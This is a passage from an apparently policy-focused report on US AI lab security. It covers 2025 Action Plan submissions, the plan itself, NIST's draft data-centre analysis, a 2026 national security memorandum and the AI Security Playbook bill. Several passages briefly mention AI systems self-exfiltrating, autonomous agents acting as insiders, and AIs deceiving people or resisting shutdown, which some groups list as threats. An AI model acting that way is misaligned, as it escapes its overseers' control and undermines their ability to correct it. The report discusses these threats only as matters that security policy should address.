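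The gap in physical protection remained in 2026. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found in June that no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre, because the government had not designated the industry as critical infrastructure. That designation brings federal coordination, security standards and resilience requirements. In August the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for it to cover the whole AI sector, arguing that no single company could defend against the threats alone. Aschenbrenner had proposed a national project from much the same premise, but ARI asked for coordination, shared information and security research. The more ambitious idea of a national project remained in H.R. 3919, a bill that called for contingency planning for government-built AI, and in IFP's proposal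 for a secure government facility.

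## What groups asked for in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

In early 2025, most groups that wanted better lab security asked for much less than a national project. On 23 January President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and two weeks later the government asked the public for suggestions. Think tanks, campaign groups and developers replied. Nearly all of them raised security, but very few asked for a rule that every developer would have to follow.

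### The request for information

On 6 February 2025, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by 15 March. Officials suggested about 20 topics, including data centres, procurement, cybersecurity and attacks on AI models, but not the theft of models from developers.

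The plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from holding companies back. The National Science Foundation cited Biden's executive order as an example. Advocates were therefore writing to an administration that had just cancelled the only federal requirement that developers report how they protected their model weights.

In late April the government published the more than 10,000 comments it had received, as the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced. The total is a poor measure of support for lab security, because the comments covered topics ranging from chip manufacturing to workforce training. NITRD, the office that collected the comments, said in *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) that officials would also consider them when updating the national plan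 for AI research.

The White House can use an action plan to direct agencies, set terms for federal contracts and land, and offer companies intelligence, but a new legal duty on every developer would normally require an act of Congress. This probably explains some of the restraint in the submissions, since groups had good reason to ask for what the White House could do alone.

### Faster construction in return for security

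The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) proposed the most detailed bargain. In its "Special Compute Zones", companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about the power that Anthropic (2025) expected training a single frontier model to need by 2027. Suitable places for the zones included federal land, retired coal sites and areas that already had nuclear plants.

A developer that built in a zone would get its permits sooner, because agencies would use emergency and national security exemptions from environmental law. It could get priority for gas turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to impose his reporting requirement. The government would also help finance new power plants.

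In return, the developer would commit to security strong enough to protect its technology from foreign states. IFP wanted to start from existing federal standards, such as the Pentagon's top tier for contractors and the strictest tier for cloud services that federal agencies use. It admitted that these standards were incomplete and poorly suited to stopping the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wanted officials to help companies directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring and test attacks.

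IFP expected this to remove the competitive disadvantage of strong security. Suppose, hypothetically, that strong security delays a developer's next model by four months. A developer that adopts it then releases its model four months after a rival that doesn't, which discourages adoption. Now suppose a cluster in a zone opens ten months earlier than one elsewhere. A developer that accepts the zone's terms would release its model six months before a rival that refuses them. If both accept, both bear the same delay and neither falls behind.

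The bargain works only if the zone saves more time than the security measures add. If faster permits for everyone cut the zone's advantage to three months, the careful company would be a month behind again. Other submissions asked for this kind of general relief. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and tax incentives but no security condition. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and did not tie faster permits to security either. If the White House had granted these requests, companies would have received much of what IFP wanted to offer in exchange for security.

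Priority for scarce equipment would be harder to give away by accident, because giving everyone priority helps nobody. It may be the most durable part of the offer.

The proposal is also weak on enforcement because IFP did not say what would happen to a developer that built its cluster quickly and later let its security slip. The government can't take back a year saved on permits, but it would have more control through loans and leases on federal land because these can carry conditions for their full term.

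IFP also wanted the Pentagon to build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies. The Pentagon would use the cluster for its own AI work and to find out which protections were practical. IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had reached SL4, though one probably could within a few years. It said classified data centres offered only a partial model, because their designers had put secrecy ahead of speed and scale. The request put no burden on companies and didn't depend on their cooperation, but a secure military cluster would not protect a model on a developer's own servers.

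### Standards, intelligence and critical infrastructure

In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for a new critical infrastructure sector, "AI and Advanced Computing", covering developers, large cloud companies and chipmakers. It wanted the government to treat developers as it treats power companies and banks. The Department of Homeland Security would be the lead agency. IAPS described the department's role as providing services, technical help and coordination, so the proposal did not include inspections or fines.

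IAPS also asked for NIST to write security standards equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5 for model weights, along with standards for algorithms and training data. RAND had warned against using its levels as a standard, but IAPS wanted NIST to write new standards of similar strength rather than adopt RAND's list. NIST standards bind private companies only if a law or contract refers to them, so this was a request for official guidance, the third of the five steps.

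IAPS also asked the government to pilot a programme for sharing cyber threat information with AI developers, modelled on existing schemes for energy and other infrastructure. It wanted developers to receive classified briefings and intelligence agencies to prioritise detecting foreign operations against the AI sector. It argued that even the richest companies might soon be unable to counter such operations alone.

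The developers liked this kind of help. Anthropic made eight requests under a heading about "dramatically" improving security at American frontier labs. Several were close to those of IAPS:

- classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat intelligence with developers
- joint monitoring of adversaries' AI abilities with American and allied spy agencies
- a higher intelligence priority for adversaries' AI development
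- faster security clearances for industry staff
- NIST standards for the cyber and physical security of AI clusters
- NIST standards for confidential computing
- security incentives in government purchasing, for systems that serve federal agencies
- a study of the security that highly autonomous models might require

Only the purchasing item on the list has any force behind it. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive asked senators for binding security requirements, but by March 2025 the company was asking for standards and incentives instead. It still favoured compulsory testing of models if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, but that concerns a model's capabilities rather than its developer's security. Anthropic also wanted officials to encourage companies to share more about how they prevent theft. That could have led towards a duty to disclose, but the company did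 not ask for one.

OpenAI's request was weaker still. Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership with the Commerce Department. In return for cooperating, companies would get classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage, and would be shielded from state laws on "frontier model security". His example of such a law was California's SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

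Lehane was stricter about data centres in other countries. He suggested that American export rules could require them to have continually updated protection for weights, cybersecurity controls and staff controls, but he did not propose the same for data centres in the US. The risk may well be greater abroad, but the weights are the same file in both places, so a thief could get them from either.

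OpenAI and IFP also disagreed about FedRAMP, the existing approval scheme for cloud services used by federal agencies. IFP wanted to hold the most advanced AI infrastructure to FedRAMP's top tier. Lehane complained that approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for commercial equivalents, with no clear evidence that it protected government data any better. He wanted a faster route and temporary waivers for testing. Both could be right, since a slow approval process may still contain useful controls, but following OpenAI's advice would make the standard IFP wanted to apply less demanding.

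The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, did not raise the theft of model weights in its *Response to the Request for Information* (2025). It asked for better measurement of AI risks, government expertise on weapons, testing facilities and international standards. It also wanted information-sharing about the dangers of the models themselves. The omission of theft is odd, because the forum has a programme of work on securing frontier models. The forum gave no reason, but its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, may have been unable to agree on a request, given that Meta published the weights of its main models for anyone to download.

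### Test attacks, audits and an option on SL5

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) wanted intelligence agencies to offer AI developers regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, and to help fix any they found. It called the developers' defences "woefully inadequate", citing a 2024 letter by former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo. It also wanted the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency to lend tools and expertise.

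A developer could refuse the tests unless it wanted defence work or other sensitive government contracts, or leased federal land for its data centres. This condition resembles IFP's bargain, but compliance is easier to check. Officials know whether a developer has let them run the tests, but a developer that promises strong security can fall short without anyone noticing.

ARI also wanted protection for employees who report dangerous activity through proper channels, even if the activity is not clearly illegal. It suggested copying the nuclear regulator's system for confidential reports.

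The Center for AI Policy, another campaign group, made the firmest demand. Its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) proposed compulsory audits of advanced AI systems by outside bodies. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) said these audits would help security agencies understand threats and "verify the security of America's leading technologies". That could include protection against theft, but the group mainly feared that AI systems would deceive people, resist shutdown or help terrorists. The center also wanted the government to recognise frontier AI as essential infrastructure, so that officials could collect data on cyber incidents.

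The two security think tanks relied more on cooperation. In *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology asked the government to help developers prepare for SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, but to let each company decide whether to use it. It also asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could work together on shared problems, such as designing a secure data centre without slowing research too much.

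This would make security cheaper but would not remove the incentive to delay it. In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology thought developers might need SL5 within one or two years, and wanted them to be able to switch to it within one to three months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force, which the institute led at the time, has since set less ambitious targets.

In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, recommended working with companies to raise "security requirements" for labs and data centres to protect against both theft and sabotage.

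The table lists the main requests on lab security. "Conditional" means a company must comply only if it wants something from the government.

| Organisation | Instrument | Responsible agency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Faster permits, equipment and finance in exchange for security commitments | A White House infrastructure chief, with the Energy Department and others | Conditional |
| IFP | Pilot SL4 cluster | Defense Department | Government's own project |
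| IAPS | Standards equal to SL4 and SL5 | NIST | Voluntary |
| IAPS | Critical infrastructure status | Homeland Security | Voluntary help |
| IAPS | Threat-sharing pilot and classified briefings | Security and intelligence agencies | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Intelligence channels and faster clearances | Intelligence agencies | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Standards for AI clusters and confidential computing | NIST | Voluntary |
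| Anthropic | Security terms in federal purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | Conditional |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Classified intelligence and relief from state laws | Commerce Department | Voluntary |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Protection of weights in data centres abroad | Export-control officials | Conditional |
| Frontier Model Forum | No request on theft of weights | None | None |
| ARI | Tools and expertise for developers | NSA, FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency | Voluntary, with contracts as leverage if needed |
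| ARI | Regular penetration tests | Intelligence agencies | Voluntary, but conditional for sensitive contracts and federal sites |
| Center for AI Policy | Third-party national security audits | Outside auditors, informing security agencies | Mandatory |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Support for an SL5 option and an antitrust exemption | Federal government | Voluntary |
| Chilukuri and colleagues, at CNAS | Higher security requirements | Federal government, working with companies | Described as requirements |

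### Security as competition with China

The submissions mostly presented lab security as a way to stay ahead of China. This matched the White House's request for comments, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which called the plan a step towards "securing and advancing American AI dominance". The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. IAPS estimated that Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones, and IFP's test of adequate security was whether it could withstand China's best state-backed hackers.

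Anthropic linked model theft to American controls on chip exports to China. A thief who copies a finished model gets the benefit of the restricted chips without having any, so Anthropic concluded that a single theft "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". This overstates the harm, because China would still need chips to run the stolen model for many users, and many more to train the next one. IAPS cited an estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to serve models, which suggests that the controls would still matter a lot after a theft. But Anthropic is right that export controls and lab security depend on each other, and the government was putting far more effort into the controls.

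Appeals to competition with China can also support lighter regulation. Lehane argued that state AI laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. If the aim is to keep a lead, a security rule is worthwhile only if it slows the United States less than it slows China. Slower progress is easier to accept when the aim is to keep a dangerous model from anyone who might misuse it. ARI warned about terrorists gaining access to advanced AI, but the other groups wrote much less about thieves who were not working for a state.

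They also gave little space to the possibility of an AI system itself being the threat. IAPS's list of research topics included "preventing self-exfiltration", which means stopping a model from copying itself out of a company's systems. Anthropic's proposed study of autonomous models touched on the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology went further, arguing that some SL5 measures would also help against malicious insiders and AI agents acting on their own. These threats would have been a reason for strong security even if the US had no rival in China.

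Foreign-born staff were an awkward subject for groups making this argument. IFP noted that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and wanted easier visas for them. It also wanted companies to get help screening staff, but did not discuss how the two aims might conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology addressed the conflict by recommending more visas for the best AI researchers and fewer student visas for people from countries that pose a high intelligence threat. Unusually, Chilukuri and colleagues also proposed regular talks with China about AI security.

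Some respondents did not regard secrecy as a form of security. Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, argued in its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) that openness helps AI meet the highest security standards. Outsiders can inspect an open model for flaws, and nobody needs to steal it. IFP proposed a reasonable compromise in which the government would support open models in general but guard those whose abilities in cyberattack or biology would favour an attacker. The government would then need a way to identify those models before their release.

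Officials required every respondent to let the government reuse its text without attribution, which makes influence hard to trace. In a paper for a hearing in January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) said that the plan incorporated feedback from the comments, but there were more than 10,000 of them. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. A researcher at IAPS welcomed the plan's centre for sharing information about AI threats. Anthropic, IAPS, OpenAI and ARI had all asked the government to share intelligence or expertise on threats, so none of them can claim much individual credit for that part of the plan.

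## What the AI Action Plan adopted and what agencies did next

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan offered developers government help against hackers and disloyal insiders, but did not require any US developer to protect its models better, even in return for federal land or faster permits. By late 2026 officials had produced a draft security analysis for AI data centres and a more detailed offer of help, both voluntary.

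### The plan's security passages

In the plan's introduction, included in *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy annotated by researchers at the think tank CNAS, the White House said it must stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing advanced American technology. The main text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has one recommendation directly addressing that problem, which is that agencies should work with the leading American developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations" against hackers, insider threats and other dangers.

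The White House gave this job jointly to the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies. It set no deadline or budget and did not list the services they would provide. The word "innovations" is broad enough to cover weights and algorithmic insights, although the main text mentions weights only in a passage supporting open models, which anyone can download. On the five-step measure, the recommendation counts as a mention, with an offer of help.

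The plan's strictest language concerns the government's own computing. The White House wanted new technical standards for high-security data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. These centres must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That wording is close to RAND's description of the SL5 attacker, but none of RAND's levels appears in the plan. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write the standards with industry.

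Homeland Security would also set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which organisations could warn each other about threats to AI systems. Its stated audience was critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and banking. The government had not designated AI development as one of these sectors, so the centre was mainly for companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models.

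The recommendations on incident response deal with AI systems that fail and disrupt essential services. NIST would add AI to the standards and toolkits that incident response teams use, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would add AI to its instructions for handling breaches. These measures might be of little use after a theft of model weights, because copying a model does not stop it from running normally.

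### How the requests fared

The table sets the main requests from early 2025 beside the text of the plan.

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligence on foreign AI projects | Anthropic | Agencies to collect and distribute it | Adopted |
| Threat intelligence for developers | Anthropic, ARI, IAPS, OpenAI | A sharing centre for critical infrastructure, and unspecified collaboration with developers | Weaker |
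| Security standards for AI data centres or model weights | Anthropic, IAPS | Standards for military and intelligence data centres, with no SL level | Weaker |
| A Pentagon pilot cluster at SL4 | IFP | High-security military data centres, with no SL level or pilot | Weaker |
| Protection of weights in data centres abroad | OpenAI | Export deals must meet American security requirements, which the plan does not spell out | Weaker |
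| Faster permits in exchange for strong security | IFP | Faster permits, with a ban on equipment from adversaries | Exchange absent |
| Critical infrastructure status | IAPS, Center for AI Policy | Nothing | Absent |
| Regular test attacks on developers | ARI | Nothing specific | Absent |
| Security terms in federal purchasing of AI | Anthropic | Terms on ideological bias | Absent |
| Faster security clearances for industry staff | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
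| Support for an SL5 option, and an antitrust exemption | Institute for Security and Technology | Nothing | Absent |
| Compulsory audits or higher security requirements | Center for AI Policy, Chilukuri and colleagues | Nothing | Absent |

The five requests that the White House adopted in some form mostly called for work by government agencies and none by companies in the United States. The White House usually dropped from them the detail needed to check the result, such as a security level or a named service.

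IFP's bargain depended on the government withholding benefits until developers accepted security terms. Instead, the White House proposed exemptions from environmental review, faster permits and access to federal land for data centres in general. The one security condition was that adversaries' hardware and software stay out of the new infrastructure. That might reduce the risk of sabotage through Chinese-made power equipment, which worried Gladstone, but it would not stop a bribed employee from stealing model weights.

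The White House attached no security conditions to federal money or contracts, though it was willing to use both for other purposes. It could not have created a legal duty for every developer through an action plan, but it did tell agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It also wanted federally funded research institutions to use only synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A similar clause could have required any developer selling to the government to meet a security standard.

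### Whose data centres the standards protect

Commentators often treated the standards for military and intelligence data centres as protection for AI companies. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), praised the plan's "emphasis on physical and cybersecurity for frontier labs". The plan's only security recommendation for private developers is the one on collaboration, which does not mention physical security. Shaun Ee of IAPS cited the data-centre standards as one reason to think the plan would protect American investment in AI from theft or sabotage.

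If the Pentagon runs a company's model in a building that could defeat a top-priority Chinese operation, but the company keeps the same weights on its own servers at about SL3, a spy would steal the company's copy. The standards would therefore not make the model harder to steal. There would still be good reasons for a secure building, because it would protect military secrets that users type into the model and make it harder for an enemy to tamper with the Pentagon's copy.

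Developers could benefit indirectly if builders and cloud companies learned from military projects how to protect commercial ones. Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS suggested a more direct connection, in which contractors would train and adjust military models in the secure centres as well as run them there. He also wanted the Pentagon to vet and monitor everyone involved in building the centres. The plan refers only to centres where models "are deployed", so a contractor could train a model in a less secure facility and then move it to the secure one. His proposal would close that gap for military models but not for a company's commercial ones.

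### Reactions and claims of influence

Many safety advocates had expected a much worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that almost everyone its author had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. It said the most praised sections covered research into how models work, CAISI's role in testing, export controls on chips, and biosecurity. It did not list lab security among these sections or among the plan's gaps, which included the absence of any mention of artificial general intelligence or any requirement that companies test their models.

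Christopher Covino of IAPS called the protection of private developers critical, because a foreign adversary could benefit from their unreleased models and research. He wanted the government to make the plan's vague recommendation specific by adding a full threat-sharing programme, specialist teams to test companies' defences, faster declassification of intelligence, and clear roles for CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). He also supported a bill that would have the NSA develop a strategy for helping the industry.

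His colleague Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders issued with the plan all promoted AI development. She asked whether the security recommendations would also get executive orders, since agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to choose what to do first. Another IAPS researcher, Cara Labrador, thought that if the federal government limited state regulation, Congress should then pass a law addressing model theft and sabotage, among other dangers.

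In CNAS's annotated copy of the plan, Janet Egan welcomed the recommendation because companies lack the intelligence to respond to sophisticated adversaries, but she added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed". She also wanted the help extended to data centre owners and operators, which is sensible because Gladstone found that operators mostly follow their customers' security terms.

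Several groups said that the White House had taken up their ideas. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists priorities from its own work that the plan "incorporates", including the AI-ISAC, high-security data centres for defence, and planning for AI incidents. The list is mostly fair as a description of overlap, but much weaker as evidence that IAPS caused it.

IAPS had wanted threat information to go to AI developers, whereas the AI-ISAC was for critical infrastructure. Three other respondents had made requests similar to IAPS's. The data-centre passage resembles IAPS's request for standards equal to SL4 and SL5, but Anthropic had also asked NIST for data-centre standards, and IFP's proposal for a secure Pentagon cluster was closer to the passage in purpose. IAPS said it had mostly discussed data-centre security in private and had yet to publish its report, so outsiders have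 little dated text to compare with the plan. The data-centre passage's description of attackers suggests that RAND's way of thinking had reached the drafters, but nearly every group in the field was using it by then.

IAPS's most distinctive idea on the list was to have AI chips report their location to help officials catch smugglers. IAPS says its staff wrote the first full report on this in 2024, and the White House used the phrase "location verification features". But a bill in Congress proposed the same thing, so the White House may not have taken the idea from IAPS. Chip smuggling is also a separate problem from model theft.

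### The first-year count

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The 61 recommendations in the top two rows make up 59 per cent of the total, but the standard for success was low, since a department could complete a recommendation by publishing a document or starting a programme. The Wilson Center found the record weakest where success depended on construction, funding or agreement with companies. The 33 unverifiable recommendations are particularly hard to interpret when they concern security, because an intelligence agency helping a developer would probably not disclose it.

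Efforts to speed up construction had made limited progress. Two data-centre projects had entered a federal programme for coordinating permits, and the Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for development. The Wilson Center found no proof yet that permits were taking less time. At one site, in South Carolina, the government was still negotiating the lease, so officials could still write the kind of security conditions IFP wanted into that lease and later ones, though the plan did not direct them to.

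CAISI's most visible work was its published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Officials can learn from these evaluations what foreign developers can do, but they do not protect American developers from theft.

### NIST's draft on data centres

The clearest result of the plan's data-centre recommendation is NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote it jointly for NIST's computer security division and CAISI, and NIST opened it for public comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It is a voluntary analysis with basic recommendations, intended as groundwork for later guidelines.

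Guo and Tomlinson examine how AI data centres differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide a data centre into four zones: outside access, management, computing and storage. The access zone is more exposed than in a supercomputer, for example, because it may receive requests from large numbers of outside users and exchange data with other systems. Several customers may also share the same chips, so one customer could find remnants of another's data in a chip's memory.

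Several of the threats they describe are familiar from the debate about lab security:

- Insiders could steal or sabotage models, and Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders too.
- Attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together.
- The small processors that administrators use to control servers remotely could give an attacker deep access.
- Customers could use a model's answers for distillation. The draft recommends logging requests and answers to detect this.

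The recommended defences include continuously checking every user and program, using confidential computing, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. Guo and Tomlinson also note that some high-security centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves. RAND's SL4 benchmark was much more specific and set a yearly cap enforced by hardware. NIST's draft sets no such limit and does not sort defences by the attacker they should stop, so an operator could follow all of its advice without knowing whether it was safe from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

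The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to related work. The draft therefore does not cover the cheap physical attack that Gladstone described, or the detailed rules on vetting and supervising staff that RAND considered essential for defending against states.

The draft also addressed a different audience. The White House had asked for standards for military and intelligence data centres, but NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. Guo and Tomlinson wrote about AI data centres in general. This makes the draft closer than the plan's wording to what Anthropic and IAPS had wanted for private industry, though it is far less demanding than SL4 or SL5.

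NIST's guidance may become mandatory for some companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the final version to influence federal contracts. It cites an earlier NIST catalogue of security controls that some contractors and cloud suppliers must now follow. Wiley advises companies on NIST consultations, so it has a commercial reason to stress this one's importance, but the precedent is real. If agencies made the new guidance mandatory in the same way, it would bind only companies that sell to the government.

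The draft mentions model weights too briefly to serve as a guideline for protecting them. It says only that operators need to classify the security requirements for data and models and protect both effectively. Guo and Tomlinson themselves wrote that AI data-centre security still lacked its own established standards, guidelines and best practices.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests that, as a stopgap, operators could start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and record where AI hardware needs different controls. The think tank also warned that standards outside classified settings rarely do enough about the signals computers emit.

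In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and CAISI published voluntary guidance for frontier developers, but it dealt with keeping models inside test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

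### Slow progress on sharing threats

More than six months after the plan, the AI-ISAC was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quoted him as saying the administration wanted "to get that relationship right" with industry.

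In July 2026 the White House announced a different group, which would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) said the group would share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems find and respond to them. Developers would mainly warn hospitals, banks and power companies, whereas IAPS and Anthropic had wanted the government to warn developers about spies.

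CISA's role then became uncertain. The agency is part of Homeland Security, the department that was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was not part of it. CISA was still not included a month later, and experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

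The government had not designated AI as critical infrastructure either. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported a new call to do so, with CISA as the lead agency.

### A fuller offer to developers

The most substantial follow-up to the plan's recommendation on private developers came on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships were meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation.

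The partnerships could include threat intelligence, joint testing exercises, help with vetting staff, research that companies could not do alone, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. Companies could also get technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum was much closer to what the think tanks and Anthropic had requested than the 2025 plan was, and it gave the NSA's AI Security Center a central role. But agencies "may" provide each kind of help, and companies may decline it. The Wilson Center counted the memorandum among the strongest public evidence of progress on national security, although in August agencies still had time left to carry it out.

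Trump gave officials 90 days to plan computing facilities for national security agencies, with "appropriate high security requirements" and subject to funding. His memorandum also rescinded Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had promised developers timely information about threats, but it made a similar offer in more detail.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, and Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. They describe a government that depends on AI it cannot build itself. Nguyen saw the security partnerships and large contracts as incentives for companies to cooperate, and the loss of contracts as the penalty for refusing. Horowitz saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but thought the White House had a credibility problem over whether it would carry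 out the memorandum.

That problem could be serious for lab security, because a developer has to trust agencies with information about its weaknesses to get their help. When Anthropic refused to lift contractual limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to let the same department vet its staff or inspect its defences, even if it needed the help.

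## The AI Security Playbook bill and the law that came out of it

In December 2025, Congress ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI, before Trump's June 2026 memorandum offered developers the agency's help. The order began as a bipartisan bill for an "AI Security Playbook", which would have included a study of how the government might build advanced AI itself. The final law had no such study, no deadlines and no requirement to consult developers. Another part of the law could do more for lab security, because it directs the Pentagon to put security requirements into its contracts with AI companies.

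### What the playbook would have contained

Representative Darin LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 11 June 2025 as H.R. 3919. His co-sponsors were John Moolenaar, a fellow Republican, and the Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. The four were well placed to promote the bill because LaHood and Gottheimer were the senior members of the intelligence subcommittee responsible for the NSA, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the senior members of the House's China committee.

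The bill told the NSA's AI Security Center to develop strategies for protecting "covered AI technologies" from theft. These were advanced systems, whether built by a company or the government, whose theft would gravely threaten national security in the NSA director's judgement. Examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in cyberattack, persuasion, scientific research, or chemical, biological and nuclear matters, and systems that can act autonomously or improve themselves.

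Biden's executive order had instead relied mainly on a computing threshold, which a company could check before training a model. Relying on the director's judgement is more flexible, because the director could include a small but dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one. It is also less predictable, which would be a serious problem if companies had to follow the rule, but matters little when only the NSA has to act.

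The bill addressed theft by states and other well-resourced groups. It defined theft broadly, covering weights, model architectures and core algorithmic insights taken through hacking, insiders, signals leaking from hardware or "exploitation of public interfaces". That last phrase seems to include distillation.

The playbook had to include:

- weaknesses at developers and data centres, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not share
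- the models, methods and other information that would most help a thief build similar systems
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks
- the levels of security, if any, that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI
- an analysis of what that involvement would look like

The final item brought the debate about a national AI project into legislation. The NSA would have had to describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build these systems in a highly secure government environment, covering the protection of weights, staff vetting, security clearances, counterintelligence and emergency plans. The bill did not authorise or fund such a project, so a member of Congress could vote for the study while opposing the project, and a frank study might have shown that it was unworkable. The bill also stated that the passage on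 security levels gave the government no new power to regulate.

The bill would have required the NSA to interview experts, visit AI facilities and review companies' own safety policies as it wrote the playbook. The agency would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect AI models from states, a description that fits RAND. The intelligence committees would have received a progress report after 90 days and a final report after 270, with a version for the public.

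### Who supported it, and why

The sponsors presented the bill as a defence against China. A press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), cited evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used "illegal distillation techniques" to learn from American models. That example supports only part of the bill, because a secure government facility with vetted staff would protect weights from spies but would not stop a company from collecting a public chatbot's answers.

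Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the House bill because ARI wanted stronger lab security. MacKenzie's announcement for ARI, *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, cited Gladstone's findings on cheap sabotage and stolen weights. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the bill a first step towards "hardening lab security by putting NSA on the case".

With Honor Action, which supports military veterans in politics, endorsed both the House bill and its later Senate companion. Both Senate sponsors were veterans and allies of the group. With Honor's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) gives a different reason for supporting the proposal, that the United States must keep its lead in AI to set the standards for using it responsibly. The group's support suggests that the proposal appealed to people outside the AI safety field, but more because they wanted the United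 States to lead in AI than because they feared what a stolen model could do.

### From playbook to guidance

The House Intelligence Committee included the playbook in its annual intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee kept the study of government-built AI but gave the NSA more time, with a progress report due after 180 days and a final report after a year. It also told the NSA to consult other agencies where appropriate, including CAISI and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

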